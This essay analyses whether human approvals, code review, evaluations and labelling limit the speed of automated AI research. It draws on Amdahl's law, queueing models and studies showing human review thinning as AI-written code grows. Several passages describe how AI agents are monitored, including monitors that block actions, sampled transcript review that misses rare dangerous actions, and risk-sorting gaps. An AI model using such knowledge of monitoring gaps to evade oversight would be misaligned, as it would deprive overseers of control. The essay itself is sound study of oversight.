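# Human approvals, evaluations and data labelling as limits on the speed of automated AI research

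## Which steps in AI development still need people?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of developing each new generation of AI models. It includes finding better training methods, writing code, running experiments, and testing and deploying the resulting models. For most of the field's history, people drove every part of this work. Since about 2025, the companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have handed a growing part of it to coding agents, which are AI models that write and run programs, read the output and work for hours without further instructions from a person. This is usually called automated AI research. Its end point would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors.

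Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims to have fully automated AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set research goals, choose which findings deserve more work, and decide whether to scale up, halt or release a system. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar division of work, in which humans supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method.

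A company can run thousands of agents day and night, but a person who must approve something does so during working hours, after their other work. If the agents get much faster and the people do not, human steps may come to limit the speed of research.

### One improvement, from idea to release

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) provides a useful list of more than sixty tasks involved in AI R&D, grouped into six categories. Envisioning's glossary entry *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) names the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, named the list after O\*NET, a US database that describes about 1,000 occupations task by task. Economists use O\*NET to estimate how much AI affects ordinary jobs, but its entry for computer research scientists is too vague to help with AI R&D. The first task in that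 entry is to analyze problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho therefore wrote Epoch AI's list themselves, based on a literature review and brainstorming.

In a made-up but ordinary case, a researcher suspects that her company's coding model stops too early on long tasks. She thinks changing its reinforcement learning would fix this. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for the attempts that score higher.

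People still make most of the decisions about which research ideas to pursue and how to divide limited computing power among teams. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI sorted its coding agents' activity by Epoch's six phases of research and found that agent use grew across them between January and August 2026, but that agents still rarely did high-level planning.

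The next step is designing the experiments, which means deciding which variants to try, what to compare them with, and what result would count as success. Agents can take over much of this work. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured progress across the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it, over 800 cumulative hours and with about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, while people chose the problem and wrote the criteria for scoring the results. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and a problem scored this way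 suits agents unusually well because they can constantly check whether they are getting closer. Most research questions have no such score until a person devises one.

In the build phase, agents write code and assemble training data. People review new code before it enters the shared codebase, and at Anthropic they now share this job with an automated reviewer that checks for bugs and security flaws. People also supply judgements for the model to learn from, many of them preference labels, which record that a judge preferred one model output to another.

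Epoch AI divides the Run category into monitoring training and evaluation runs, maintaining large computing clusters, and keeping the live service stable for users. A later update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that agents working alone succeed at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing the code that serves finished models to users. These rates measure only ability, and a company could well keep requiring a person's approval to launch a large training run even if agents never got the launch wrong, because the run ties up a great deal of expensive hardware.

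During analysis, automatic tests settle many questions about the results, such as whether a program the model wrote works. For other questions, such as how good a legal memo is, a person with the right training has to read and grade the output. Someone must then judge whether the gain is real and worth scaling up. Epoch AI split this sort of task especially finely because people disagree about how soon AI systems will acquire the "taste" it requires. Epoch AI's example is deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for post-training (the stages that follow a model's initial training on bulk data).

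The researcher then writes up what she found so that others can act on it. This phase is the most likely to change in nature. Epoch AI notes that AI systems may not need to write a memo of key takeaways if they can communicate with one another in other ways, although a memo would still be useful as long as a person has to read it at the next step.

Epoch AI counts deployment to the public under Run, so a confirmed improvement passes through that phase a second time before it reaches users. Before a release, the company tests the new model against its safety framework, which is its published set of rules on which tests and safeguards must precede further training, internal use or release. It may also run an A/B test, in which users randomly get the old or the new version. Then a person or a committee approves the release. Internal use can begin earlier, so a model may be speeding up work on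 its successor before its public release.

### Which steps hold up other work

A step in this sequence delays the project only if it is a serial gate, meaning that later work must wait for it, so its duration adds to the total. The approval of a release is a serial gate because no user gets the model until the release is approved. A historian who interviews the team while the experiments run may work for months without delaying the project.

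Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents includes one check that the agents must wait for and another that they don't. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated online monitor checks every action before it goes ahead, usually within seconds, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate offline system looks at the agents' activity afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of these a week reach a person, but the agents don't wait for that person's review.

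Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August. If people had checked each one before the agent acted, at ten seconds per decision, it would have taken about 2.8 million hours, or a full month's work for more than 16,000 people. Anthropic keeps human oversight affordable by having people review very few decisions, and they see a bad action only after the agent has taken it.

That calculation concerns throughput, the number of items a step can handle in a given time. Latency is the time one item takes to pass through the step, including waiting. For example, a code change that takes 20 minutes to review might arrive at 4 p.m. on Friday and get its answer at 9 a.m. on Monday, 65 hours later. A second reviewer with the same working hours would double throughput without shortening that delay. Moving some of the existing review hours to the weekend would shorten the delay without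 increasing the number of changes the team can check each week.

Limited throughput causes delay once work arrives faster than a step can handle it. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each change can check 24 in an eight-hour day. If agents start to submit 30 a day, six are left over each evening. After four working weeks the backlog is 120 changes, or five full days of reviewing, even though each check still takes 20 minutes. The hours people spend on oversight therefore don't show how much it slows research, because the delays that matter are mostly waiting times.

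The table lists the human steps from the example, sorted roughly by Epoch AI's phases, and the work each step can delay.

| Human step | Phase | What waits for it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting priorities | Decide | All work on the chosen idea |
| Allotting computing power | Decide, Run | Large experiments and training runs |
| Writing rubrics and test tasks | Design | Any measurement of success |
| Reviewing code | Build | The merging of the change, and whatever builds on it |
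| Giving preference labels | Build | Training that needs new labels; nothing, where old ones will do |
| Grading outputs | Analyze | The verdict on skills that automatic tests cannot score |
| Judging results | Analyze | The decision to scale up or drop the idea |
| User studies and A/B tests | Run | Full release, if the company makes it depend on them |
| Safety review and release approval | Run | Internal use or public release |
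| Reading flagged agent transcripts | Run | Usually nothing |

Several entries depend on a company's own rules. A developer can require a user study before release or let it run afterward, and can delay internal use until a safety review is finished or allow it sooner. Waiting also slows research less when people and agents have other work to do. A researcher with ten ideas in progress loses little if one is held up over a weekend, but an approval that all ten need, such as for the next big training run, can hold up all of them.

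### How much of the work AI already does

Epoch AI's list comes with a scale for how far current AI automates each task:

- 0: AI adds nothing.
- 1: AI is an occasional convenience, for looking things up or polishing a text.
- 2: AI assists. It speeds up parts of the task, while a human mostly drives and reviews everything.
- 3: AI collaborates. It does large chunks under close direction, and the human makes the calls and stitches the pieces together.
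- 4: AI leads. It completes most of the task from a high-level request, and the human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs".
- 5: AI is autonomous, with little or no human involvement.

Denain, Kwon and Ho call their ratings "quite subjective" and the list a first attempt. They also allow that future systems might make progress by routes that do not resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would miss. The scale is also limited for questions of speed because it does not record time. A task is at level 4 whether an agent works for ten hours and a person approves the result in one minute, or the agent finishes in ten minutes and the result waits a week for approval.

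In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applied this scale to the company's own AI R&D. It introduced the R&D Automation Index, a prototype that estimates how much of that work Anthropic's model Claude performs. As of August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the work (level 4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and Claude had not reached level 5 in any area Anthropic measured.

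The ratings call for some caution because Anthropic's own models made them from Slack messages and other work records. The company itself points to the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-made work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Work records also omit any checks that engineers make without writing them down, so the index may overstate Claude's part. The same omission presumably affected the February ratings, though, and would be unlikely to explain a rise from under 1% to 26% on its own.

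Even if the figures are exactly right, they show a shift in who does the work, while people still approve it. Level 4 by definition includes a person who approves the output, and only level 5 removes that step. If Claude led all of Anthropic's research at level 4, every task would still end with a human decision, and people would probably face more decisions than they do now because the agents would produce more.

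People still do some steps in AI development because AI cannot yet do them well. OpenAI's later update estimates that agents working alone complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. On that trend, the need for human help with such tasks will shrink as models improve. People do other steps, such as approving a release, because the company or a law requires a person to answer for the outcome, and these will last until somebody decides to drop them. Code review belongs to both groups, since it exists partly to catch errors that a good enough model would catch and partly so that someone at the company understands what is in the codebase.

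So far the human steps have not prevented AI research from accelerating considerably. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's main estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. People at Anthropic told METR that the gain came mainly from AI assisting people and much less from fully autonomous work. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would become a significant bottleneck in the next twelve months, but was not confident of this. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most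 informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

METR's list of possible bottlenecks omits human approval, and doubling the speed of research would reveal little about whether it is one. A team working at twice its old speed can absorb occasional waits of a few days, but at ten times the old speed those waits would take up far more of the schedule. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a process left at its old speed limits the speed-up of the whole. Anthropic has already invoked that law for its own code review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If research labour became nearly free, a company could have any experiment designed, coded, run and written up as soon as someone asked for it, though computing power would still be scarce. Which of the human steps in the table would then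 set the pace, and by how much would it slow the rest?

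## How much can a human delay slow a faster research process?

Amdahl (1967) argued that linking many processors to work on a problem side by side could speed up a computation only by a limited amount. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were data housekeeping, which seemed to have to happen in sequence. He thought a machine built for a single purpose might halve that share, but that cutting it to a third was highly improbable. Extra processors could not speed up the remaining housekeeping, so they could make the whole computation at most five to seven times faster. The argument became known as Amdahl's law, and it also applies to a research team whose agents get faster while its people do not.

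### The cap on the speed-up

Suppose a research cycle takes one unit of time and human steps take up a share h of it. Everything else takes 1 − h. If AI makes everything else s times faster, that part shrinks to (1 − h)/s, while the human steps still take h. The speed-up is the old duration divided by the new one:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

As s grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up approaches 1/h and never passes it.

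Suppose a research cycle takes 100 days, 20 of which are human steps. If agents do the other 80 days of work ten times faster, that work takes 8 days and the whole cycle takes 28, which is 3.6 times faster than before. If they work a hundred times faster, the cycle takes 20.8 days, or 4.8 times faster. The cycle can never be more than 5 times faster, because the human steps still take 20 days. Once the agents are ten times faster, speeding them up further can save at most 8 days, while halving the time for human steps would save 10.

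| Human share of the old cycle | Speed-up if the rest runs 10 times faster | Speed-up if the rest runs 100 times faster | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |

The cap has little effect when research speed doubles, as METR estimates for Anthropic. Without human steps, agents would have to do everything twice as fast. If human steps took 20% of the original time and got no faster, agents would have to do the rest 2.7 times as fast.

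The share h is a share of wall-clock time, including waiting, not of the work. Anthropic, for example, says the direction-setting that people might keep doing is a single-digit percentage of the work, but 5% of the work does not imply a cap of a 20-fold speedup.

### When work arrives faster than people can check it

Amdahl's formula treats the 20 human days as fixed, but faster agents can lengthen them by adding more items to the reviewer's queue. The simplest model has one reviewer, items that arrive at random moments, and reviews that vary in length. An item then spends an average of 1/(capacity − arrivals) days waiting and being reviewed, where capacity and arrivals are both measured in items per day.

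A reviewer who can handle 10 items a day spends an average of 48 minutes on each in an eight-hour day. If 8 items arrive a day, each spends half a working day on average waiting and being reviewed. At 9.5 a day, that rises to 2 days. A 19% rise in arrivals quadruples the delay because the reviewer, working at the same pace, has less spare time to catch up after a busy morning. At 20 arrivals a day, the delay never settles at an average, because the backlog grows by 10 items every day.

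This can undo nearly all of the speed-up. Suppose the 20 human days in the example consist of 40 consecutive reviews that take half a day each. If arrivals from all of the company's projects rise from 8 to 9.5 a day, each review takes two days, and the 40 reviews take 80. Even with agents working ten times faster, the cycle lasts 88 days, compared with 100 originally. Delays would be shorter in many real cases, because a project waiting for approval also stops sending the reviewer new work. The backlog can grow without limit only if agents keep submitting work while their earlier submissions wait.

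Giving the reviewer an AI assistant may not shorten the wait either. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team that does some tasks with AI help, where a few of the AI's mistakes go unnoticed and need repair later. The average task then takes less human time, but a small number take much longer and delay everything behind them. For illustration, suppose 8 items arrive at random over an eight-hour day. If each takes exactly 48 minutes to review, an item waits 1.6 hours on average before its review starts. If AI help cuts nine in ten reviews to 10 minutes but the tenth takes 5 hours, the average review falls to 39 minutes, but the average wait rises to 3.6 hours. In the paper's model, AI help can let an overloaded team keep up only if reviewing and later repairs together take less human time than doing the tasks by hand.

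### Ways round a gate

A company can let agents start the next cycle while people are still checking the last one. In the 100-day example, with agents ten times faster, a new cycle can then start every 8 days instead of every 28. That is 12.5 times the original pace of one cycle every 100 days, and above the cap of 5, which assumed that the steps run one after another. But each new cycle builds on unreviewed work. When people finish checking the first cycle on day 28, agents have already finished two more and are halfway through another.

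If people reject one cycle in ten and the company discards everything built since, an accepted cycle still takes only about 11 days on average with overlap, against 31 without it. Overlapping takes about a quarter more agent work, and so more computing power. It also requires two or three reviews to run at once, which is easy if the 20 days are mostly waiting but expensive if somebody has to work throughout them. Faster agents increase the amount of work that a rejection could discard. At a hundred times the old speed, they would finish 25 more cycles while people reviewed the first.

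Starting the next research cycle before the human step is finished fails when nobody can undo the work, for instance once a flawed model has reached users. It also helps less when the next cycle depends on a human choice, such as which of several results to scale up, because agents have to guess and may guess wrong.

Another option is to let each approval cover more work. If one 20-day approval covers ten 8-day cycles, the ten cycles take 100 days, ten times the old pace. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported a similar result from computing. His team at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physical simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. Only 0.4% to 0.8% of each program was serial. Amdahl's formula would still have limited the speed-up to roughly 110 to 200 times, but the team measured more than 1,000. Gustafson explained that people with a faster machine usually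 run a larger problem on it, with a finer grid or more time steps, while the time for loading the program and starting up stays the same.

The parallel holds only if approving a large batch takes no longer than approving a small one. That is roughly true of a decision to give a team a block of computing power for a month, but not of code that somebody has to read line by line. If approving ten cycles takes ten times as long, the gain disappears. Batching also postpones the first human verdict, in the example from 28 days to 100, so people cannot use the first cycle's result to redirect the other nine.

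Adding reviewers can greatly shorten a queue. With 9.5 arrivals a day, a second reviewer who shares the queue cuts the average time in the system from two days to about an hour. At 20 arrivals a day, two reviewers can only match the inflow, so the queue doesn't settle, but a third brings the average down to about 70 minutes. Extra reviewers don't shorten the review itself or speed up a decision that only one executive may make.

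Hiring is also slow compared with the growth in what agents produce. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff numbers at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If the number of reviewers grew at that rate, they could keep up with agents whose output tripled every year, but not with agents whose output grew tenfold. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations set a maximum load per reviewer. When the load exceeds it, they should add reviewers or give up some speed by pausing low-priority agents or deliberately slowing the system down.

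Finally, people can check a sample and let the rest through. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows that if the amount of work needing review grows at a steady percentage rate while reviewers' hours stay fixed, the backlog stays finite only if the share reviewed falls towards zero. A reviewer who reads 10 items a day can review half of them when 20 arrive and 1% when 1,000 arrive.

Random sampling works for finding common faults and judging general quality, but it is unreliable for catching rare, dangerous faults. If one item in twenty has the same defect, someone who reads ten random items a day has a 92% chance of seeing it within a five-day week, however many items there are. If one dangerous item is hidden among a day's 1,000, the same reader has a 99% chance of missing it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends sorting by risk instead, with automated rules for minor, reversible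 actions and a person for irreversible or novel ones. This depends on accurate sorting, because no person reviews an action that the rules wrongly mark as minor.

### Delay inside a feedback loop

The calculations so far treat each cycle as a separate job. In AI research a better model also helps to build the next one, so a delay in one cycle postpones the help that later cycles would have had from it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes this loop with four quantities:

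- The recursive gain, a, is how strongly a more capable AI would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way.
- Operational closure, χ, is the fraction of that gain that survives evaluation, integration, training and deployment and reaches the successor system.
- Frontier hardening, σ, is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult.
- The end-to-end delay, τ, is the time before an improvement returns as better research.

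He combines the first three into a reproduction number, R = χa/σ, which works like the one for an epidemic. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later cycles if R is above 1, and its effect fades if R is below 1.

Human steps can reduce χ, the share of the gain that gets through, or lengthen τ, the delay. One of Burtsev's scenarios starts with a = 6, σ = 2 and χ = 0.5, which gives R = 1.5. If overloaded reviewers let through only 30% of the gain instead of 50%, R would drop to 0.9 and the loop would stop amplifying. R does not depend on the delay, so a slow approval that eventually passes everything cannot stop the amplification. It does limit the amplification rate, which cannot exceed ln R/τ however fast the research itself becomes. With R = 1.5 and Burtsev's assumed delay of half a year, the limit is about 0.8 a year, so the extra capability from an improvement takes at least ten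 months or so to double. If human steps made up one of the six months of delay, removing them would raise the limit by a fifth.

Burtsev stresses that closure can be high with many people still involved if they evaluate and integrate AI's contributions efficiently. He also warns that human review may become a bottleneck as throughput rises. He chose the half-year delay as a plausible value, and no direct estimates exist for a, χ or σ. Depending on the value he gives a, the time between his markers for human-level AI and superintelligence ranges from about 53 years to under six months. The model is therefore useful for working out how a human step harms the loop, but of little use for estimating how much.

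Some steps would also have to wait even if no people were involved. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that adding researchers speeds up progress only as far as they can divide, coordinate and recombine the work. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, since they must first find, install and test each improvement. Similarly, parts of an AI training run need the results of earlier parts, and a million AI researchers would need ways to avoid repeating one another's work. He notes that researchers have barely studied how quickly these limits might ease.

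Such limits would keep s low in Amdahl's formula, so human steps would matter less. If agents could do their 80 days of work at most five times faster, the 100-day cycle would take 36 days, and removing every human step would cut it to 16, a little over twice as fast. If agents could work a hundred times faster, removing the human steps would cut the cycle from 20.8 days to 0.8, or 26 times faster. So the faster people expect automated research to be, the more reason they have to care about human approvals.

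Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating without growth in human labour or computing power. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1: how much algorithmic progress rises with research effort, how much research effort rises with AI capability, and how much capability rises with better algorithms. They put the first at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score. The loop can then sustain itself only if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%.

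Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual return at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using AI, or about 9% for each of those points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true return is probably below 9%, though they believe it is rising.

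"Not yet" is a fair but weak conclusion from this. The first of the three numbers rests on an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The paper also lists a newer estimate of ten times a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, and a 9% return would pass it. But if staff were only twice as productive, the return would be about 4% and the loop would fall short on either estimate. Human limits affect the middle number. If agents can help with only some parts of research, each further gain in capability adds less, because the remaining parts still have to wait for people.

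### Why the human share does not stay fixed

Cunningham and colleagues leave to future work the question of which research tasks companies choose to automate as AI improves. That choice affects every cap in the table above, because the caps were calculated as if people kept doing the same steps and each step took as long as before. Saving one day of human time shortens the old 100-day cycle by 1%, but it shortens the 28-day cycle by 3.6%. A two-day wait for a signature that nobody minded before becomes one of the largest delays left, so somebody will probably try to remove it.

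A company can often shorten the human delay and still keep the person. Suppose only 4 of the 20 human days go to reading, discussing and deciding, and the work waits in someone's inbox for the other 16. With reviewers on call, the human steps would take 4 days and the whole cycle 12, which is 8.3 times faster than the original. The maximum speedup would rise from 5 times to 25 times without dropping any checks. The company could then shorten the 4 days by asking for briefer reports or dropping some checks, but it would start to give up oversight.

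Amdahl wrote of bottlenecks in computers, "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks", but he added that designers had overcome one obstacle after another. Anthropic suggests that spotting and fixing bottlenecks may become an organisation's most important skill. The human share can also grow. Anthropic's staff, working with more capable models, now produce far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, so people have to spend more time choosing among them.

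*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research in which AI takes over more tasks as it improves and people move all their hours to the tasks that remain. Even with unlimited AI labour, the maximum research output depends on how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. If it can't at all, Amdahl's law limits output to 1/h times what people produce working alone, where h is the share of tasks that still need them. When that share is 20%, the limit is 5 times. With the degree of substitution in Tadepalli's calibration, it is about 62 times. AI progress keeps accelerating by itself in 49% of his simulations. In 80% of them, the tighter limit is how much research AI can do per unit of computing power, rather than how quickly the human-only tasks disappear.

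Those encouraging results apply to labour, not to waiting. Ten extra people can read more reports, but they cannot finish a month-long user study in three days. Tadepalli also assumes that a company always divides tasks between people and AI to get the most research done. An approval that a company or a law reserves for a person breaks that assumption, and if later work has to wait for it, Amdahl's much lower cap applies.

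## Is human review of AI-written work already the bottleneck?

Anthropic says that human code review already holds up its work. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

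Quantity matters to reviewers, though, because they have to read the lines. If engineers review one another's code, each must on average read as much as each produces. An engineer who spent an hour a day on reviews in 2024 would need eight hours in 2026 to read at the same pace. Engineers don't have eight hours a day for reviews, so either changes wait longer or people read them less closely. Long waits would make review a bottleneck on research, while less careful reading would let research continue at speed with weaker checks.

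Anthropic calls review a bottleneck but gives no waiting times. Review also delays only part of its code. The 80% figure is Claude's share of merged code, and Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90% or more including scripts and experimental code. A researcher can usually run a one-off experiment from a script that no colleague has read. Work has to wait for review when a change must enter the shared codebase, for example when a new training method goes into the next model.

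At OpenAI, people now supervise more hours of work than they work themselves. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent labour for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents' total running time had been shorter than people's working time. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks agents completed successfully. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

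The 3.1 workdays come to about 25 hours of running time per person per day. If agents spent it all on six-hour tasks, each person would oversee about four tasks a day and step in on at least two. That is not many interruptions, but an agent that gets stuck in the evening may wait until morning for an answer. OpenAI counts interventions but not the hours agents spend waiting for them, so its figure shows that agents still depend on people without showing how much this slows them.

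Agents have also removed some human delays. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

### What happened to review at one company

The most detailed evidence comes from outside the AI companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized firm that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before they are added to the shared codebase. The firm gave the researchers its records of AI use and 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2026.

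The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of the rise came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after first using the tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. They are more confident that AI raised output than they are about the size of the increase, because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it.

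The number of pull requests at the firm grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice as many as before.

| Pull requests at the firm | Before the surge | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
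| Median size in lines | 35 | 61 |

Total volume tripled, so the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell even though their number rose about 1.7 times, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The number with no human review rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers kept up their close reading, but most of the additional pull requests did not receive it.

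At first, pull requests queued. The 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge or rejection peaked at 66 hours in 2025. It fell in early 2026, but only because fewer pull requests went through close review. Among those that still got a written comment, it peaked near 114 hours and stayed at about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

If the firm had kept its old standard of written comments on 39% of pull requests, and its reviewers had commented on no more pull requests than they actually did, volume could have grown only about 1.7 times instead of 3.1. This is a rough estimate, since reviewers who stopped giving silent approvals would have had more time to comment. It still suggests that close review would have prevented much of the gain from AI.

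He et al. found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After adjusting for how busy developers were, the study found they were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. But it had no data on service outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain. Developers also undo a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, and close review is one way to notice it.

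### Less comment on more code

Open-source AI projects, whose code and reviews are public, show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined projects from 224 organisations as part of a proposal to audit whether developers understand the work they approve. It compared the first quarter of 2024, when its methods detected no AI-written pull requests, with the three quarters to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests.

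The share of pull requests that got a human review stayed near 80% for changes without detected AI use. Humans reviewed AI-assisted changes somewhat less often, with a median gap of about 8 percentage points, but the gap vanished when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the data by contributor. Among reviewed changes, though, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early 2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for changes without detected AI use.

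The fall in comments per line on supposedly human-written code has at least two explanations. Reviewers with more to read may give everything less attention, or the group may contain a lot of undetected AI code. Bodkin and colleagues could trace AI use in only 17% of pull requests by the end, and they treat that as a minimum. Comments per line can also fall if AI writes wordier code, even if reviewers spend as long on each change as before.

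Regular contributors' median code output rose 183% over the period, to nearly three times its earlier level, while comments per line fell to a little under half. Together, these changes imply about 1.3 times as many comments in total, and the figure for AI-assisted work is about 1.1. These estimates are crude because the code and comment figures cover somewhat different groups of contributors, but they resemble the software firm's experience, in which close human reading grew little while the amount of code multiplied.

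Changes from automated accounts get the least human review. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. The share of their changes that humans reviewed fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% counting only projects that were active throughout.

Skipping review can make AI-written work look fast. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that pull requests that people produced with AI closed sooner than other kinds, and that most of them closed without an explicit review. At the software firm, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge than other work by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. The two findings are compatible because only reviewed changes have to wait for a reviewer.

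Some staff at the AI companies describe the same drift. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and who places Anthropic at a stage of adoption where automated reviews check the code and people step in only for exceptions. These are individual accounts, not measurements, but they make it doubtful that waiting for careful human reading is still the main bottleneck at either company.

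### The limit after code review

Code that passes review may still go unused. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the extra code through later stages. It combines public data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's records of AI use. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The estimates below are for developers who adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside a person, and then agents that work alone.

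| Output per developer | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. AI can produce work at a stage, but that work counts only after a person reviews it, unless AI becomes good enough to need no review. As in Tadepalli's model, the gain depends on how easily one input can substitute for another. Demirer and colleagues estimate this elasticity of substitution, σ, at 0.25. When σ is below 1, even unlimited AI output yields a limited gain.

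The limit also depends on θ, the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives 1% more from the stage before. If AI made the earlier stage infinitely productive while human effort stayed the same, the later stage's output would grow by a factor of

(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

With σ at 0.25, the exponent is −1/3. If θ is 0.5, unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%. If θ is 0.9, output would slightly more than double. In practice developers would move their own time to the later stages, which the formula does not account for, so the true limit is probably higher.

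The results are consistent with a human limit, but they do not show that the limit is code review. After the initial fall from lines to files, the gain drops most steeply between pull requests and projects, which suggests that developers mostly made more changes to a similar number of projects. A release can also contain more changes than before, so counting releases may understate the gain. At He's firm, most of the extra work passed review, as the share of pull requests that merged fell only from 91% to 85%. Deciding what to ship, testing the finished product and finding users for it may limit software more than reviewing code does. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in the main online stores but no increase in total use.

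This last part of the chain slows an AI company's own research less. A better training method helps the next experiment as soon as it enters the shared codebase, whether or not the company releases a product made with it.

### Can automated review take over?

Anthropic has responded to the shortage of reviewers with a Claude model that reads each proposed code change before it can merge. Based on a retrospective test, Anthropic estimated that running this review on every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, before they reached users.

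This result is useful because those bugs had slipped past every check Anthropic used at the time, but it doesn't show that the automated reviewer can replace people. About two-thirds of the bugs would still have got through. The sample also leaves out bugs that human reviewers had caught, since those never caused an incident, so the test can't show whether Claude would have caught them too. A test on known bugs also doesn't measure false alarms, which take people time to dismiss.

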